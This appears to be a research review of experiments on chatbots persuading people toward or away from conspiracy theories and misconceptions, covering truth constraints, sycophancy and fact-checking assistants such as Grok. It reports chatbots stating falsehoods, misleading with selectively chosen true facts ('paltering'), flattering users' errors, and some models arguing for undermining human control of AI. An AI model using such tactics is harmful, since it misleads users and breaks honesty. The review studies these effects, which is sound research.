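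One participant in the first study was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, a theory known as "chemtrails". The chatbot described supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in the air. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and they wrote that people needed to stand up and demand an end to the spraying. This was an extreme case, since only 8% of the bunking group moved by 40 points or more.

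Bunking raised belief in both old and new theories. In the first study, belief rose by about 14 points for theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy and by about 20 for theories about COVID-19. For theories about election manipulation, it rose by 13.6 points after bunking but fell by only 5.6 after debunking, which could be due to chance. Only 56 people chose that subject, though the result resembles the small effects that *Dialogues on Democracy* found for election fraud.

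Some of these increases in belief may not have been errors. Participants chose their own theories, and a few conspiracy theories are true or still disputed. The screening also let in loosely related subjects such as cover-ups and sightings of mysterious animals. Costello and colleagues use conspiracy theories as a stand-in for poorly supported claims, so the averages measure how far a chatbot can move people towards such claims, but not exactly how many false beliefs it created.

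### Were the two effects really equal?

None of the first three studies had a control group that chatted about something unrelated, so it's hard to say whether bunking and debunking were equally strong. In the repeat of the debunking experiment with GPT-5.2, the control group's ratings fell by 1.4 points without any debunking. If ratings in the first study would have fallen by the same amount on their own, bunking added 15.0 points and debunking removed 10.7. The right adjustment is unknown, because people who are unsure may drift differently from believers. The total gap of 25.7 points between the two groups doesn't depend on this adjustment, because any drift would affect both equally.

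Debunking was more likely than bunking to produce very large changes in belief. In the first study, 16% of the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, twice the share in the bunking group. Smaller shifts were more common after bunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that bunking persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, whereas debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs.

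The limits of the rating scale could explain part of this difference. If the starting ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants began above 60 and couldn't have risen by 40 points, while only about a tenth began below 40 and couldn't have fallen by that much. Among participants with enough room to move 40 points, the shares who did would be closer, at about 18% for debunking and 12% for bunking.

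Truth may also add most to a chatbot's persuasiveness when people already have a firm opinion. Jones and colleagues had chatbots argue for right or wrong answers, and found that arguing for the truth gave a chatbot an advantage only when students were very confident in their first answer. In their first experiment, 24 students discussed the question they felt least sure about with a chatbot that had been right in all four earlier conversations but now argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved an average of 46 points towards the false answer.

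Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, which may be where a true claim has the least advantage over a false one. Their results don't show whether a chatbot could persuade a firm sceptic to believe in chemtrails. But existing beliefs seem to matter, because debunking worked less well, relative to bunking, on people who already believed many conspiracy theories.

### Telling the chatbot to use only true claims

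In the third study, the chatbot still had to persuade people that the theory was true or false, but Costello and colleagues now told it that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". To check whether it did, they had one language model list the factual claims in every conversation and a second, connected to a search engine, rate each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The second model rated 95,705 claims across the three studies, or about 40 per conversation.

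Without the constraint, standard GPT-4o's claims averaged 77 when it argued for a theory and 89 when it argued against one. With the constraint, they averaged 90 and 91. A few sentences of instruction nearly closed the gap, so most of the earlier falsehoods can't have been due to a lack of accurate information.

The constraint weakened bunking in two ways. First, the chatbot more often failed to follow its instructions. It failed in about 15% of bunking conversations, where its first reply made no attempt to argue for the theory, compared with less than 1% of debunking conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these failures and found that the chatbot often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, about as much as in a debunking dialogue.

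The other way was that the chatbot became less persuasive even when it complied. We can estimate how much from the overall average. If *x* is the rise in belief in the 85.4% of conversations where it complied, then

0.854 × *x* − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.6

and *x* is about 7.8 points. That is two-thirds of the 11.9 points in the second study. The paper's first version instead describes a 67% reduction, but 67% seems to be the share of the effect that remained. The same version reports that complying conversations moved belief 3.2 points less than comparable debunking ones, which also gives 7.8 if we subtract it from 11.0.

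By this estimate, each mechanism accounts for about half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6. The estimate assumes that the theories the chatbot did not defend are as easy to promote as the rest. That may be wrong, because a theory with no true facts in its favour is hard to defend honestly. Costello and colleagues allowed for this in their 3.2-point comparison by prompting the model to write opening replies for and against every theory and comparing only the theories for which it wrote both.

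The constraint barely weakened debunking, and the small change could be due to chance. A chatbot soon runs out of true facts that support a baseless theory, as with the claim about coffee and height. This may also explain why permission to lie seems to have mattered here but not in the political debates that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, since policy questions usually have true facts on both sides.

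The constraint works as a safeguard only if whoever writes the chatbot's instructions includes it. Costello and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't expect it to stop someone who is determined to mislead people. It is more useful to a company that wants its own assistant to be accurate and is worried about the effects of persuasion.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

A chatbot that couldn't lie could still use true facts to make a case for chemtrails. It could say that the US Army sprayed a fluorescent powder over St. Louis during the Cold War without telling residents, that governments pay for aircraft to seed clouds, and that some scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It could add that laboratories find aluminium in rainwater.

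The chatbot would leave out that aluminium is the most common metal in the Earth's crust and gets into rain as dust. It also wouldn't mention that the white trails behind aircraft are mostly ice, formed when water vapour from the engines freezes, or that cloud seeding is meant to produce rain or snow, not to control behaviour. Someone who heard only the chatbot's side could reasonably become more suspicious.

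Costello and colleagues think selective use of true evidence explains why bunking still worked under the truth constraint. They call this "paltering", meaning misleading people with true statements. Even without the constraint, most of the chatbot's claims in bunking conversations were accurate. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three studies. The simulated sycophant that could report only true facts misled its users in a similar way.

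The comparison between more and less accurate conversations wasn't randomized. A theory with some real evidence behind it would give the chatbot more true things to say and might also be easier to believe. The third study provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people to a bunking chatbot, and nearly all of that chatbot's claims were accurate. Belief rose by 4.6 points among its users and fell by 11.0 among people whose chatbot argued the other way under the same constraint.

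Omission is only one way to slant true information. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. Each model wrote one summary with neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a university that wanted more students to enrol. When writing for an institution, even the model whose choice of facts changed most left out, on balance, only about one more unfavourable fact in every ten summaries.

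The models changed the order and wording much more. They tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe them in more flattering terms, for example by changing a cost of up to $8,900 to "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues didn't test whether these changes affected readers. A chatbot discussing chemtrails can also draw on far more than six supplied facts, so omission probably matters more there.

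Models may learn some of this without being told to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback was associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. That kind of training also makes chatbots more agreeable, so an assistant could support a user's mistake with accurate but one-sided facts even if its makers trained it not to state falsehoods.

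### Which models will argue for a conspiracy theory?

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models would try to promote a claim, separately from whether they succeeded. The researchers told each model to persuade a user, played by another model, who started out almost certain the claim was false. A third model classified each reply as an attempt to persuade or not, and its labels matched those of human judges 84% of the time. Of the 600 claims, 100 were conspiracy theories, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried to persuade the user of these nearly every time.

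In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found some change from earlier ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

The fourth study by Costello and colleagues tested newer models with people. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for it when instructed to. Someone told to expect a bunking dialogue with GPT-5.2 would therefore usually have had one closer to debunking. In the third study, conversations in which the chatbot wouldn't promote the theory lowered belief considerably, so a model that ignores such instructions may reduce false beliefs as well as prevent harm.

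GPT-5.2 seems much less compliant than GPT-5.1 was, but we can't tell how much of that is a difference between the models. The earlier tests used ready-made claims and simulated users who rejected them, while the people in Costello and colleagues' study supplied their own theories and were unsure about them. A model might respond differently in each case. All four models also have newer successors, so their ranking is weak evidence of which chatbots would comply now.

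The comparison does show that a capable model won't necessarily promote a conspiracy theory when instructed to. But users can't count on this, because the same instruction produced opposite conversations depending on which company's model received it, and a person chatting on a website may not know which model they are using.

### What people thought of the chatbot, and what they would post

People who talked to a bunking chatbot had little reason to suspect it. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5), found it more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the debunking group. The second study gave similar results, and people's ratings of bias did not differ significantly between the two chatbots in either study.

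The July 2026 version reports that people rated the debunking chatbot more highly in its comparison of all the studies together, but reports the opposite in its discussion. The two labels in the pooled comparison may have been swapped by mistake. But the paper doesn't report the fourth study's ratings separately, so we can't rule out that people in that study preferred the debunking chatbot by enough to reverse the overall result. The preference for bunking is therefore well supported for GPT-4o in the first two studies and uncertain beyond them.

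It would make sense for participants to prefer the bunking chatbot, because they had picked theories they found partly plausible. It could agree with their suspicions, while the debunking chatbot had to challenge them. People in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments likewise saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased.

A conversational style may add to this trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for checking the information helped users become more sceptical. But a person in a bunking dialogue would have to want to use such a tool, and the ratings give little sign that people felt the need.

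Costello and colleagues also asked what people would post publicly, and here bunking and debunking didn't have equal and opposite effects. One possible reason, from research they cite, is that people who share fake news damage their reputations. Someone persuaded that chemtrails are probably real might still hesitate to say so under her own name, while someone with new arguments against the theory has less to lose. If that is the reason, beliefs that come from bunking would spread less readily than the changes in private ratings suggest. Answers about posting are only intentions, although other work that Costello and colleagues cite found that people's stated willingness to share political news in surveys correlates with what they share on Twitter.

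### Correcting the belief afterwards

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people with false beliefs the study had just given them. After the final ratings, everyone in the bunking group read that the AI might have misled them and that some of its statements were false, and had to answer questions to show they understood. Then they talked to a second chatbot, which could see the whole earlier conversation and was instructed to correct each false claim in detail.

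The correction lowered belief to below its starting level, by 5.8 points in the first study and 3.2 in the second. Belief also fell considerably after the correction under the truth constraint, even though the first chatbot had made few false claims for the second one to rebut. New conspiracy beliefs formed in a conversation with a chatbot therefore don't seem hard to remove, at least when the correction is immediate.

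But people who were misled and then corrected still believed their theory more than people who had only talked to a debunking chatbot. Belief in the debunking groups fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points, so the difference was about 6 points in the first study and 10 in the second. Some effect of the bunking may have survived the correction. However, the correcting chatbot had to rebut particular false statements, whereas the debunking one had to argue against the theory as a whole.

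The correction also took place under nearly ideal conditions. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had the transcript of the first conversation, and after participants were told that the first chatbot might have misled them. Participants could easily guess which answer the researchers now hoped for. Outside an experiment, someone who has had the same conversation may repeat its claims to friends for weeks before anyone disagrees, and whoever does disagree won't have the transcript.

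Because everyone in the bunking group received the correction, the experiments also can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. In the 2024 study, debunking had measurable effects after two months, but a belief picked up in a single conversation could fade sooner, or become firmer if the person looked for more evidence.

### Arguing for a claim and agreeing with a user

Arguing for a claim on instruction is a much stronger treatment than agreeing with a user. The bunking chatbot tried to make the person more confident in the theory whatever she said, and it had instructions to keep arguing if she raised a doubt. It made about 40 factual claims per conversation.

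An agreeable chatbot follows the user's lead. If she says chemtrails are real, it may agree, and if she changes her mind, it will probably agree with that too. It may also affirm a false claim without giving any evidence. So a rise of 12 or 14 points after bunking isn't an estimate of how much sycophancy changes people's beliefs.

The closest available figure for the effect of a chatbot's agreement is much smaller. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot instructed to validate people's political views, such as those on gun control, raised their certainty by about 4 percentage points. The comparison is rough because many people have settled views on gun control, while the people in the bunking experiments were unsure by design. An agreeable chatbot also has less of an opinion to agree with when someone is unsure.

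The two kinds of conversation can still overlap. Someone who asks an agreeable chatbot for the best evidence that the government sprays chemicals may be told about the powder over St. Louis and the aluminium in the rain, but not about dust or ice. For that reply, it makes little difference to her whether the chatbot was following her lead or a researcher had told it to promote the theory. The father who asks for a three-week plan to get his son off coffee, however, gets a plan with hardly any claims about coffee and height.

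## Do the debunking results carry over to an ordinary assistant?

An optimist could reason from the debunking dialogues to the public at large:

- When a chatbot argues against a false belief, people believe it less, and the effect can last for months.
- Public assistants run on the same kinds of models as the debunking chatbots.
- People bring their false beliefs to these assistants.
- So as more people use assistants, false beliefs will become less common.

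The first premise has good experimental support, at least for people who agree to take part in a study, and the second is true. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises don't establish that the assistant will argue against the belief. The debunking chatbots did so because researchers instructed them to. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and its only information about the user's belief is what she chooses to write.

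### The same model with and without an instruction to correct

Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested how much the instruction matters. They asked Americans with full-time jobs to rate ten statements about money from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without saying that all ten were misconceptions. One was that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy, which ignores the stock's price. Each participant then saw the statement they had agreed with most. These statements had an average rating of 56.

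In the second of three studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups and analysed the ratings of 721 of them:

| Group | Change in belief, compared with the group that defined terms | Became at least 5 points surer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o told to correct the misconception | −49 points | 8% |
| GPT-4o told to discuss it neutrally | +2 points (not significant) | 28% |
| Wrote out their reasons, no chatbot | +1 point (not significant) | 20% |
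| Defined financial terms, no chatbot | – | 11% |

Neutral discussion didn't change people's average confidence in their mistaken beliefs, but it made more people surer of them than writing out their reasons did. Others must have become less sure, or the average would have risen.

Ross and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can make a belief seem reasonable just by discussing it without objecting. The chatbot in their study may also have endorsed some of the misconceptions. When they asked GPT-4o five times how much it agreed with each one, its answers sometimes ranged from agreement to disagreement, and for several misconceptions the average answer was agreement.

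This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a default assistant on misconceptions people already hold, but the neutral chatbot wasn't quite a default assistant. Its instructions were to "maintain neutrality" and not to change the person's mind in any direction, so it may have held back corrections that GPT-4o would otherwise have given.

The correcting chatbot also had other advantages. Its instructions included arguments from finance professors, and according to the paper, only this group had a conversation of several turns. The researchers excluded people in this group who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but they didn't apply that rule to the other groups. In all, they excluded 24% of the correcting group and 1% of the neutral group. If the excluded people had changed no more than those who defined financial terms, the 49-point effect would shrink to about 37 points.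 That is still large, but we can't credit all of it to the instruction to correct.

In the first study, corrections lasted at least ten days among the 41% of people who returned. The second had no follow-up, so we don't know whether the people who became more certain stayed that way.

### Default assistants and political facts

Better evidence for the optimist comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They found that 32% of chatbot users, or about 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. The survey doesn't show how many of those questions contained a false belief.

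The researchers then had 1,147 people research two political topics, such as immigration and climate change. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model with no special instructions, and others used a search engine. Before and after, everyone rated their agreement with true and false statements on a seven-point scale. Agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 points among chatbot users and 0.10 among search users, while agreement with true ones rose by 0.13 and 0.08. The difference between chatbots and search was too small to distinguish from zero.

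Ordinary assistants moved beliefs in the right direction on public matters. The effect was small, at 0.18 points or 3% of the length of the scale, compared with 12 to 17 points out of 100 in the 2024 debunking experiments. But these participants were not chosen for believing the false statements, so many of them had little false belief to correct.

In a further trial, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, and again found no difference from the default version. This doesn't rule out an effect, because the sycophantic chatbot could have made people on both sides surer without changing the average rating, as with Dana and Omar. The average ratings were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that the sample included people on both sides. The researchers also measured extremism, but they counted only people who crossed from one side of the scale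 to the other, so they would have missed people who became surer of their own side.

### Users choose the question

Participants in the debunking studies wrote out their beliefs and reasons because the researchers asked them to. People using an ordinary assistant decide what to ask and how to word it, and their existing beliefs affect the wording.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rated how healthy they thought it was, and wrote a search term they would use to find out more. The less healthy they thought it was, the more likely they were to search for its risks (correlation 0.34). Only 8% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for her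 may type "coffee health risks" because she wants to know what the risks are.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search matters by assigning search terms at random. On six topics, people who searched Google for opposite things, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", had opinions 0.3 to 1.4 standard deviations apart afterwards. Another 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries. On three of four topics, the two groups' opinions differed by about half a standard deviation, even though the answers included the other side. The wording can also affect behaviour. Among 346 Dutch students, 52% of those who had searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for the risks.

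But people don't usually phrase their questions so one-sidedly. When Leung and Urminsky let people write their own search terms on six set topics, 66% to 91% of the terms were neutral. They also asked 751 people their opinion of caffeine before and after a search. Someone who started out one point more favourable than another person ended up 0.64 points more favourable if both used their own search terms, and 0.55 points if both searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Slightly more of the initial difference therefore remained when people used their own wording, but most of it remained either way.

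The effect could be larger with chatbots, because a message can reveal much more about the user than a search term. In the Pander Score tests, some models made a claim sound more likely to be true to users who seemed to believe it. But a chatbot can also correct for a one-sided question. In another of Leung and Urminsky's studies, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half got the most relevant answer to their question, and half got an answer that covered several perspectives. The broader answers led to more positive views of ageing, and people found them just as useful.

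Users also decide whether to have the conversation. A person who is sure that NASA faked the moon landings has little reason to ask an assistant about it, and experiments that pay her to discuss it can't show how often she would do so unpaid. They also don't show which chatbot she would pick, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones.

### The missing experiment

The existing studies differ in almost every respect that matters for the optimist's argument:

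| Study | Participants and starting belief | Chatbot's instruction | Length | Last rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, debunking | 2,044 believers in a conspiracy theory, at about 82 out of 100 in the first experiment | Argue against the theory | Three rounds | Two months later, in the first experiment | Belief fell by about 20% |
| Costello and colleagues, bunking with standard GPT-4o | 814 people unsure about a conspiracy theory, at 25 to 75 out of 100 | Argue for or against the theory | About 6 minutes | Same session | +11.9 or −12.9 points |
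| Ross and colleagues, second study | 721 people with a financial misconception, at 56 on a scale from −100 to 100 | Correct it or discuss it neutrally | Short replies | Same session | Large fall, or no average change |
| Batista and Griffiths, default assistant | 105 people with a new guess about a number rule | None about which examples to give | Two examples | Same session | Confidence rose by 5.4 points |
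| Luettgau and colleagues, first trial | 1,147 people with mixed views on political statements | None | About 18 minutes for two topics | Same session | Small fall in false beliefs, as with search |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 1,364 people discussing personal choices | Agree, challenge or stay neutral | 12 conversations | Three weeks | Agreement made people no more certain than neutrality |

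None of these studies combines people who are convinced of something false, an assistant with no instructions and a follow-up after months. An experiment that did would recruit people who are confident in a misconception and randomly assign them to a default assistant, an affirming one, a correcting one or a chat about something else. Participants would raise the subject in their own words, then rate their belief straight afterwards and again several months later. Because convinced people have little room to become surer, these ratings could miss an effect of affirmation, so the researchers would correct everyone at the end and see which group's belief fell least.

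The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, each group needs roughly

16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

people. In Costello and colleagues' repeat of the original debunking dialogue with GPT-4, the standard deviation of people's changes in belief was about 21 points. Detecting a 3-point difference would therefore take nearly 800 people per group, or more than 1,100 if a third dropped out, as happened over two months in the 2024 study. Repeated conversations are feasible, since 84% of the people assigned to a chatbot in the three-week study completed all 12.

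Ethics may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because it would be hard to justify having a chatbot reinforce people's false beliefs about vaccines and leaving those beliefs uncorrected for months. Researchers could choose harmless misconceptions for the affirming group. The default group raises fewer objections, because people already use such assistants. Costello and colleagues list experiments on "entrenching believers" among the important next steps.

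### How much agreement would cancel the benefit?

Until someone runs that experiment, the bunking and debunking results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that in a share *q* of conversations about a false claim, the chatbot argues for it and raises belief by *b* points, and that in the rest it argues against it and lowers belief by *d* points. Average belief then changes by

*q* × *b* − (1 − *q*) × *d*

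which is zero when *q* = *d* ÷ (*b* + *d*). If the chatbot argues for the claim more often than that, average belief rises. These are the break-even points for the models that Costello and colleagues tested without removing their safeguards:

| Model | Belief raised by | Belief lowered by | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 52% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 71% |
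| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 61% |

The last three figures are less certain because only about 320 people talked to each of those models. GPT-5.2 has no break-even point because belief in the theory fell by 14 points even when researchers told the model to promote it.

An assistant that just goes along with a false claim probably raises belief much less than a chatbot told to argue for it, so these figures aren't forecasts. If affirmation raised belief by only 4 points while correction still lowered it by 12.9, the break-even share would be 76%. The participants were also unsure of their theories, whereas believers who start at 82 have less room to move up, which would raise the break-even share further.

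Other factors could make the debunking effect smaller with an ordinary assistant. An assistant that corrects someone in a single sentence may change their mind less than a chatbot that argues for several minutes. People who like being agreed with may also come back more often, so conversations that affirm users' claims could become more common.

Break-even is also a low standard. Suppose that an assistant affirms 40% of users' false claims and corrects the rest, and that each response shifts belief as much as it did with standard GPT-4o. Average belief in the false claims would fall by about 3 points, whereas correcting every claim would lower it by 12.9. The users whose claims were affirmed would still become more mistaken.

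Optimists can reply that current assistants are far from 52% on well-known falsehoods. When testers state such claims plainly, recent models correct nearly all of them without being told to. So the optimists' missing premise is mostly true for someone who asks directly whether vaccines cause autism.

This argument is weaker when people don't ask directly whether a claim is true. Some models that reject a falsehood on its own let it pass when it is part of a task. Suppose that an assistant affirms 5% of falsehoods in direct questions and 80% of those in tasks. Its overall rate would reach 52% if about 63% of the falsehoods it received came in tasks. A reply that builds on a false claim probably raises belief much less than one that argues for it, so average belief might still fall. But tests that only ask models whether a claim is true will overestimate how often people who already believe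 it get a correction.

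## What would a public fact-checking assistant have to do differently?

Testing how often a fact-checking assistant is right doesn't show whether people who read its answers end up better informed. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested a chatbot that recognised 90% of false headlines, but people who read its fact-checks became no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

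### When the fact-check is wrong or unsure

DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. They asked one group which headlines they believed and another which they would share. Within each group, some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to see those fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks written by people. ChatGPT 3.5 called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13.

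Among people who saw the chatbot's fact-checks, belief in the four true headlines it called false was 13 percentage points lower than among people who saw none, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9 points higher. Two headlines are too few to show that unsure answers generally increase belief in false headlines. But such answers often included phrases like "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as support.

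Across all the headlines, the fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in the true ones. ChatGPT's narrowed it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. The difference probably comes more from the quality of the verdicts than from distrust of machines. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew that AI was involved.

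The wording of a verdict also matters. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people rate statements before and after reading an AI reply. Detailed replies in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. People who moved away from the AI's position had often misread it, and these shifts were more common when the reply sounded unsure. A fact-checking assistant should therefore state plainly whether a claim is true, false or unsettled before explaining why.

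Assistants that can search the web still need good sources. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models did poorly at judging exactly how accurate a claim was, even with web search, and did better when researchers gave them selected high-quality evidence. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics. When Huo tested search summaries on foreign propaganda, Google's debunked it most of the time and Bing's mostly didn't.

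### Asking Grok

On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans.

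In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X and found that 18% were requests to verify something. About 77% of users called on Grok only once, and its answers rarely reached anyone but the person who asked.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in a later version of the research by Renault and colleagues, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 therefore came close to the human standard, but the fact-checkers themselves often disagreed about these posts.

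Grok and Perplexity also gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, on 13.6% of the posts that both rated. If each of those posts was clearly true or false, one of the two assistants was wrong about each post. Those errors alone give them an average error rate of nearly 7%, not counting the posts that both got wrong.

Renault and colleagues also showed such fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when the researchers named the chatbot, reactions differed by party for Grok's fact-checks but not for Perplexity's.

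We can learn little about sycophancy from these results, because people who ask Grok for a fact-check often just write "is this true?", which doesn't reveal what they think. Grok might do worse with someone who had already made up their mind. Its answers are also hard to check. Wack and Warren collected requests from early 2026 and found that only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

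### Telling the model not to agree

The simplest remedy for sycophancy is an instruction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested one on three models, but not on people. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches and asked each with no opinion attached, with a wrong opinion and with a right one. They then repeated the opinionated versions with an instruction not to go along with the user unless the facts supported it. The models could answer only yes, no or uncertain. These are the percentages of correct answers, with and without reasoning, a setting in which a model works through a question before answering:

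| Model | No opinion | User wrong | User wrong, with instruction | User right | User right, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 61.3 | 56.1 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek | 51.5 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 56.7 | 54.8 | 51.6 | 63.9 | 57.2 |
| Doubao | 44.3 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 52.7 | 42.5 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 62.8 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 69.5 |

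The instruction made only Qwen more accurate when the user was wrong, and it made every model 1 to 10 percentage points less accurate when the user was right.

Some of that loss is harmless, because a model that agrees with everyone will be right whenever the user is. With reasoning on, Qwen was 15 points more accurate for users who were right than for users who were wrong, and the instruction cut that gap to 1 point. A fact-checker's answers should be this independent of the user's opinion. For Doubao with reasoning, though, the gap stayed at 10 or 11 points and accuracy fell for everyone.

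Whether the instruction produces more correct answers overall depends on how often users are wrong. For Qwen with reasoning, it added 7.2 points when the user was wrong and cost 6.6 when the user was right, so it helps only if more than

6.6 ÷ (7.2 + 6.6) ≈ 48%

of the opinions users state are wrong. For DeepSeek and Doubao, it didn't help at any share.

The instruction often replaced wrong answers with uncertain ones. When users were wrong, the share of wrong answers from Doubao without reasoning fell from 22% to 12%, but the share of uncertain answers rose from 36% to 50%. An uncertain answer might harm a reader less than a wrong one, but it still doesn't correct her. The models couldn't search the web or explain their answers, so an assistant that can do both might lose less accuracy.

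A fact-checking assistant may do better if it is told to consider what it would answer had the user assumed the opposite. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that this worked better than telling models not to be sycophantic, which helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Models given the instruction still responded to real evidence. The test involved only models, not human users.

### Choosing evidence without seeing the user's opinion

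An operator could also keep the user's opinion away from the part of the system that judges the claim. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, especially when the user sounded certain. Turning a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than simply telling the model not to be sycophantic. If the father writes that he is sure coffee is stunting his son's growth, the system could first rewrite this as "Does coffee stunt growth?" and look for evidence on that.

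*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a stricter version, in which a model can query a copy of itself whose prompt leaves out which side the user is on. In 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner, both models mostly adopted the copy's decision. These disputes have no factual answer, but a fact-checking assistant could use the same method to judge a factual claim.

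Researchers have tried these two methods only on models, but some evidence from people supports the principle behind them. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, examples chosen regardless of the participant's guess led to far more correct answers than the default assistant's examples. The system has to hide the user's opinion when it searches as well as when it writes the reply. Requiring the assistant to say only true things would stop it from inventing evidence, but it could still pick only the facts that support the user's opinion.

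An assistant could reach its verdict without seeing the user's opinion, then read her reasons and explain how the evidence bears on them. The debunking chatbots answered people's own reasons, which may have helped. The system shouldn't hide everything the user wrote from the copy that reaches the verdict, because people sometimes bring good evidence. If she gave a source, the system could pass it to that copy without revealing her opinion.

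*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the headline data from DeVerna and colleagues, favours combining independent human and AI judgements over giving people the AI's advice. That could give a platform more accurate labels for its posts, but a label wouldn't correct someone's misconception unless she read and believed it.

### Warning users

Warnings worked well in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. But when Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings on people, the warnings lowered trust in a sycophantic chatbot without measurably reducing its influence.

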